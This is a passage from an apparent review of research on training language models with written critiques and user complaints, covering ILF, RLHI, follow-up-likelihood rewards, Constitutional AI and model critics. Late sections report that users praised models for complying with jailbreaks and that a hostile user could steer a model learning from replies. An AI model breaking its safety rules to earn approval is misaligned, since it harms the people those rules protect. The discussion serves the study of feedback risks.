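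Old critiques also focus on the wrong faults. Suppose a model leaves out something important in 77 of 100 summaries and gets a fact wrong in 16. After training, it leaves something out in only 20 but gets a fact wrong in 25, because its summaries now contain more facts. (The second pair of numbers is invented.) Inaccuracy is now the more common fault, but about five in six of the old critiques concern omissions. Researchers can't simply attach old critiques to new summaries either, because a critique such as "Mention that the writer wants dating advice" doesn't help if the new summary already mentions it.

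A reward model doesn't have this limitation, because it learns to score any summary, even ones no annotator has seen. In the ILF study, it could therefore pick the best of 64 new summaries, and in full RLHF it scores fresh outputs at every update. A run of 1,000 updates with 256 outputs each would require 256,000 scores, and annotators would take about 13,000 hours to write that many critiques. A program could also use the reward model's scores to fill feedback templates with the language model's latest answers. Unsurprisingly, newer algorithms that need a critique of every fresh answer have relied on language models to write the critiques.

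Reward models eventually go out of date. As training changes a model's outputs, they look less like those in the original comparisons, and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. Scheurer and colleagues cite 2022 research in which models trained on comparisons were more likely to learn undesirable behavior the further they moved from their starting point. They don't know whether this also happens with critiques, but they found that ILF moved GPT-3 further than finetuning on human summaries did, with a KL divergence of 1.10 against 0.55 on text written without a prompt. This surprised them because the refinements were closer than the human summaries to what GPT-3 would have written. A larger shift might help explain ILF's results, but it would also make the critiques go out of date sooner.

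Another way to reuse old critiques is to train a model to write new ones. Scheurer and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 to read a draft, write a critique and then write the refinement. The model could then critique and rewrite new drafts without human help. Its win rate was 26.1%, compared with 36.0% for ordinary ILF in the same evaluation. The researchers suspect that writing both texts was too difficult for the model, or that it needed more data or better settings.

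### Two and three rounds of ILF

Scheurer and colleagues also repeated ILF on a much smaller scale. They trained GPT-3 on 100 first-round refinements and had it summarize 100 new posts. Then they collected critiques of those summaries and trained the same model further on the resulting refinements. A third round added another 100.

They compared these models with others that had trained on equally many refinements from the first round only. They also tried pooling the refinements from all rounds and starting again from the original GPT-3, which they call training from scratch. The last column shows how often evaluators preferred the model with data from later rounds:

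| Model with later rounds | Compared with | Refinements each | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, continued training | First-round data, continued training | 200 | 53.2% |
| Two rounds, continued training | First-round data, from scratch | 200 | 49.4% |
| Three rounds, continued training | First-round data, from scratch | 300 | 50.9% |
| Two rounds, pooled, from scratch | First-round data, from scratch | 200 | 48.9% |
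| Three rounds, pooled, from scratch | First-round data, from scratch | 300 | 55.6% |

Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the 53.2% to 46.8% result in the first row could easily be chance. Only the last row stands out, at almost three standard errors above 50%. That result would be hard to attribute to chance even after allowing for the five comparisons.

Scheurer and colleagues suggest that three rounds helped only with pooled data because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. The third-round refinements may have been better, but continued training on them could have erased some of the benefit of the first two rounds. Training from scratch on the data from all three rounds together avoids this.

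The results with 200 refinements don't fit that explanation very well. If forgetting were the main problem, pooling should have helped there too, but it made no difference, and Scheurer and colleagues say they don't know why. They also say training settings may have affected the results. The continued models used settings tuned for 100 examples, while the researchers retuned the first-round models' settings at 200 and 300.

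The second round also began with a weak model. In the main experiment, ILF with 100 critiques did worse than text-davinci-001, which had written the first-round drafts. So the second-round drafts were probably no better than the first, and may have been slightly worse. An outside model did the rewriting in every round, so that step didn't improve either. The pooled data may have helped because its drafts came from several models and had a wider range of faults, not because the drafts got better each round.

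Scheurer and colleagues planned a follow-up in which the model trained from scratch on the pooled data would also write the next round's drafts. This would take more computing, because every round repeats the training on all earlier refinements, but it wouldn't require extra critiques.

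## Can users or other models supply the critiques?

Each round of ILF needs people to critique the latest model's answers, and few teams can keep hiring annotators for that. But chatbot users already complain about the answers they get, and other language models can comment on as many answers as a team likes.

Chatbots were learning from users before ChatGPT. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that estimated how satisfied its partner was. When the conversation seemed to be going well, the partner's replies became new examples to imitate. When it seemed to be going badly, the chatbot asked what it should have said and trained to predict the answer. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) collected FITS, a dataset of feedback on chatbots that search the internet, including ratings, free-form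 comments and reasons for failure. The "users" in both projects were crowdworkers whom the researchers asked for feedback. More recent work looks for feedback that people give without being asked.

### Finding complaints in ordinary conversations

A user who got the short summary of their post about the breakup might reply, "You left out that I'm asking for advice." That is a good critique, but a program has to find it among messages that change the subject or ask for something new.

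In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% retried the same request with feedback, 5% retried it without feedback, and only 1% praised the answer. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages retried a request with feedback, presumably because satisfied users had already left.

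Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled conversations by hand and found far more feedback. In their WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn on. GPT-4o counted feedback in only about 45% of follow-up messages, even including praise and plain repetition. Different definitions and the small sample of 34 conversations must explain some of the gap. But automatic detection is also unreliable. When Liu, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o-mini against their own labels, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

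A genuine complaint can still be bad training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Training on that correction would teach the model to give vegan recipes to everyone. They had Gemini 3 Flash decide which complaints would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and it kept 47.9% of them. A human annotator agreed with 86% of the decisions in a sample. If the 47.9% share also held for the new attempts in WildChat, about one user message in eight would contain a generally useful comment. A service would then need about 40,000 user messages to match ILF's 5,000 critiques, which is very few for a popular chatbot.

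Users also differ in how much they explain. In their experiment with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared simulated user comments at three levels of detail. The table shows how often a model fixed the error:

| The comment explains | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no comment) | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
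| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The comment that the answer is wrong works like a feedback template. With either model, it produced about a third of the gain from a full critique. The model that planted the errors also wrote the comments, so the full critiques were always correct, whereas real users' complaints are sometimes wrong.

### From a complaint to a weight update

Jin and colleagues use complaints much as ILF uses critiques. In their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), the model rewrites its answer in light of the user's follow-up and is then trained with DPO to favor the rewrite over the original. The prompt also contains a "persona", a short summary of the user's preferences that a language model writes from earlier conversations. In the vegan recipe example, the model can therefore learn to leave out the cheese when the persona mentions a vegan diet.

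The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers replaced all of ChatGPT's answers in the conversations with new ones that Llama wrote to fit the surrounding context. The complaints were therefore about answers no longer in the training data, and some may not have applied to the replacements.

Another approach needs no rewrite. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability of each token in the original answer with and without the user's next message in the prompt. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ the answer and $o$ the user's next message, the signal for token $y_i$ is

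$$A_i = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of the rest. In the paper's example, a user wants a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." With that reply in the prompt, the words after "YES" become less likely, so training lowers their probability.

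CUT makes a similar comparison with the opposite sign. CUT prompts the model for an answer that matches the criticism, so criticism makes a mistake more likely. This method prompts the model to use the future message as guidance, so criticism makes the mistake less likely. It therefore depends on the model using the message as advice. If the model instead used the complaint as a clue to what the answer had been, training would reinforce the mistakes.

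Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on about 50,000 follow-ups from 14,000 conversations. One set of conversations came from WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat that contains signs of feedback, and another was a random sample of WildChat. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Before training | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
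| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics and programming (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they required no annotators or reward model. Imitating the answers in the same conversations lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas learning from the follow-ups raised it to 46.1. Follow-ups that changed the subject did little harm, because they barely altered the probabilities. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the signal was close to zero throughout the email.

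### Do the users' words help?

The best test compares rewrites that use a complaint with new answers written without it. Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini write both kinds for prompts that had led to complaints, and finetuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 examples of each. MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench of longer and more detailed requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat prompts:

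| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The complaints improved results on the short questions and worsened them on the detailed ones, badly for Mistral. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that the models learned to guess what users wanted but hadn't said, which is unhelpful when the request already contains everything that matters. An annotator criticizes an answer to a fixed request, but a user's next message often changes the request. The training example omits that message, so the model is trained on an answer with extras that the user hadn't yet asked for.

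Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead attribute such results to faulty judges. In their experiments, a rewrite made without feedback often had better style but kept the error, and the judge often preferred it anyway. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote both rewrites for real conversations and only the one made with feedback fixed what the user had complained about, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that one just 34% of the time. The results on real complaints are less reliable than those on planted errors, though. A general bias against feedback also can't explain why the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, where the judge was also a language model. And Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training, so they can't rule out that models learn bad habits from complaints.

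The RLHI results suggest that users' complaints help more when the test takes the user into account. On requests from 100 WildChat users, with each user's history available to the judge, the model beat ChatGPT's original answers 32.5% of the time before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the complaints, and 52.0% after training on rewrites made with them. The complaints therefore accounted for 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which doesn't take individual users into account, they added only half a point (35.2% against 34.7%).

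The complaints were also of little use without a filter. When Jin and colleagues skipped quality filtering, their method gained only about 3 points over the untrained model on either kind of test, compared with 23 and 18 with filtering. The filter used reward models, and discarded any rewrite that one of them scored below the original. Another version of RLHI used a reward model instead of the complaints, choosing among 64 answers to each prompt and taking the persona into account. It reached 77.9% on AlpacaEval, more than twice the result from complaints. This version also trained on new answers generated during training, so the comparison isn't purely between ratings and critiques, but it gives no reason to stop using a good reward model.

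RLHI's experiment on mathematics used generated comments in place of real user feedback because no public dataset of real conversations about difficult problems was available. The researchers took 10,000 faulty solutions in which people had marked the incorrect steps, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". This is a feedback template filled in from ratings of individual steps. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, so a template can evidently be useful when the rating behind it shows where the mistake is.

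### Who is giving the feedback?

Nobody chose the users in these datasets to be representative. WildChat offered free access to GPT models in exchange for conversation logs, and many of its users came for one purpose. Jin and colleagues had to exclude requests related to Midjourney, an image generator. They also kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, who may want different things from people who give up after one bad answer. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 85% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and 5% a casual one. A model trained on their complaints would learn that people want formality.

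A few talkative users can also dominate the data. Training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same number of examples from 10 users.

Praise carries a more serious risk. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, a dataset from a site where people compare models, many of these prompts were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Users praised the model for complying, so treating all praise as a good rating would reward the model for breaking those rules.

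Deliberate manipulation could work in the same way. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on replies from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, it beat its original version more than 85% of the time by that user's standards. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model quickly adapted. This is useful in a personal assistant, but it also shows how little text a hostile user might need to change a model that learns from that user alone. Training on replies from thousands of other users too would weaken the attack, though a coordinated group could still succeed. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish good intentions from bad ones, and they suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the model's prompt.

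Hired annotators know their comments will train a model, but a user complaining to a chatbot may not. The complaint may also contain private details, such as a partner's name or the state of a relationship, and a rewritten response can repeat them in the training data even if the complaint is left out. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent, but they used public logs in their experiments and didn't test how a company might obtain either.

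### Predicting the reply instead of waiting for it

Most answers get no useful reply, but a language model can estimate which reply an answer would get. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) turns this into a score. The researchers wrote 30 positive replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and 30 negative ones, such as "You didn't adhere to my instructions." For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the score is

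$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30}\log p(f_j^+ \mid x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30}\log p(f_j^- \mid x,y),$$

where $f_j^+$ and $f_j^-$ are the positive and negative replies. This reverses the procedure in Chain of Hindsight. There, a rating determines which fixed sentence goes with the answer. Here, the probabilities of fixed sentences produce the rating.

The subtraction makes the score much more accurate. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full score agreed with the recorded preference in 66.4% of pairs, averaged over eight datasets, compared with 54.7% for positive replies alone and 57.5% for negative replies alone. One likely reason is that some answers, such as those that end with a question, make any short reaction less probable, and the subtraction cancels that effect.

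Several conventional reward models did better, and the best reached 76.3% after training on about a million annotated pairs. The follow-up score rose to 71.0% when the researchers finetuned the scoring model on 100,000 written comments from UltraFeedback, which GPT-3.5 had rephrased to sound like a user talking. So critiques can be useful even if they are used only to improve the model that produces the ratings.

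The researchers then used the score to pick the best and worst of several answers and trained on the pairs with DPO. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.7% to 33.2%, but Qwen2-7B-Instruct's fell from 29.7% to 28.8%. When the scores came from the finetuned model instead, both reached about 34%. No real user had replied to any of these answers, so a model was already substituting for people.

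### Three ways to build a model critic

Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a model critique its own answers instead of using human critiques. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. The researchers then show it a principle from a written list and ask it to explain how its answer falls short, then to rewrite the answer. They can repeat this with other principles. They then finetune a model on the prompts and rewritten answers, as in ILF. People wrote the principles and a few examples of the format, and the project still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness.

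The critiques may have contributed less than the step's name suggests. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for rewrites without critiques, and found that critiques made small models' rewrites more harmless but made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its rewrites were generally better than the original answers.

Language feedback models are smaller, cheaper models trained to reproduce a larger model's feedback. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) trained agents to carry out tasks in simulated environments, such as putting a clean slice of lettuce in the refrigerator. A program described each scene in words, and GPT-4 identified the steps in an agent's attempt that had brought it closer to the goal. Taking the lettuce to the sink counts as progress, but cooking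 it doesn't. The researchers trained a small model to make the same judgments, let the agent act again, and trained it to imitate the steps that the small model labeled as progress.

This method also used no human critiques, although the agents began by imitating existing demonstrations. One round of training in unfamiliar environments raised the share of completed tasks by 3.5 to 12.0 percentage points. For the same number of tokens from the large model, using it to judge steps worked better than using it to choose actions, especially where there were many possible actions. Despite its name, the basic language feedback model only answers yes or no, so the agent learns from ratings. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version that explains its verdicts, and it performed just as well. A person can use the explanations to check the feedback model, but the agent doesn't learn from them.

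HelpSteer3 instead begins with human critiques. Its training data contain about 245,000 of them, with up to three for each of 81,642 answers. Wang and colleagues used these critiques to train a feedback model, and used 14,461 human edits to train a second model that revises answers according to the feedback.

The editing model often returned the original answer unchanged, probably because human editors had left most of the text alone, so copying already predicted most tokens correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore built a set of comparisons between good edits and two kinds of bad ones, copies and edits that ignored the feedback. The project needed these comparisons to discourage copying even though it had more written feedback than almost any other.

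In March 2025, the full system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, using a 70-billion-parameter model to write the first drafts. DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model at the time, scored 92.3. The system generated many drafts, critiques and edits for each request, so its score reflects a lot of extra computing as well as good critiques. It improves answers at the time of the request and doesn't retrain the model that writes the drafts, though its edits could serve as ILF training data.

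### How reliable are model critics?

By 2024, trained models were competitive with people at critiquing code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI found that evaluators preferred a model's critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs. The model caught more bugs than the contractors did, but it also invented some. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. The model's critiques were a big improvement on InstructGPT's from 2023.

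More recent evidence shows that a critic's accuracy depends on what else differs between the texts it compares. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an original answer and a copy with one planted error, it chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. When it compared two rewrites by Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which had fixed the error, it chose correctly only slightly more than half the time. The second test used harder cases, since it included only errors that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix unaided. But the two rewrites also differed in many other ways, including style, which can distract a judge.

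Models also tend to miss the same faults when critiquing that they miss when writing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of rewrites by the smaller Qwen3-8B. Gemini chose the corrected rewrite 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error itself without feedback, and 72.2% when it couldn't. Qwen3-8B judged its own rewrites correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

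Suppose a model trains on its own criticism and misses 10% of the faults in its answers. If it misses them at random each round, two rounds leave 1% of the faults. But if it misses the same 10% every time, those faults remain however many rounds it runs, and the model keeps training on answers that contain them.

Experiments on training with self-written critiques have had mixed results. The Constitutional AI model became more harmless, although its critiques were often wrong. The GPT-3 model that Scheurer and colleagues trained to write its own critiques and refinements did much worse than one trained with ordinary ILF. This may be because a harmful answer is often easy to recognize and replace with a safe one, while improving a summary requires identifying the particular fact that is missing.

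### What can people still add?

One view is that people should now write critiques mainly to train and test model critics. In support of this, a long reinforcement learning run produces more answers than any team could hire people to criticize. A small human sample can also show where a model critic fails. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people check 110 of the automatic verdicts on planted errors and 65 of those on real complaints. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 for planted errors but 0.24 for real complaints, so 65 labels were enough to show that the real-conversation results depend on an unreliable judge.

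The other view is that people know things a model critic can't supply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that judges overlook corrections made with user feedback because the feedback contains information that isn't in the model's weights. If so, the model couldn't get that information by criticizing itself. Experiments by Yen and colleagues fit this view, since model critics without the grading criteria barely helped, while a critic with them helped a great deal. Preferences are an even clearer case, because a model can't learn from rereading a pasta recipe that the person who asked for it is vegan.

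*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one user message can call for several changes, each suited to different circumstances, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change. A person or another model still has to decide how widely each complaint applies, and so far models have mostly done this.

People aren't ideal for checking long answers either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted human judges to compare pairs of rewrites but gave up because the answers were too long and technical. Even the annotators who checked single corrections, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, couldn't be certain that a correction hadn't broken something else. A team with only a few hours of human time would probably do better asking people what they wanted and which facts the answer got wrong than having them check whole answers for faults a model can find.
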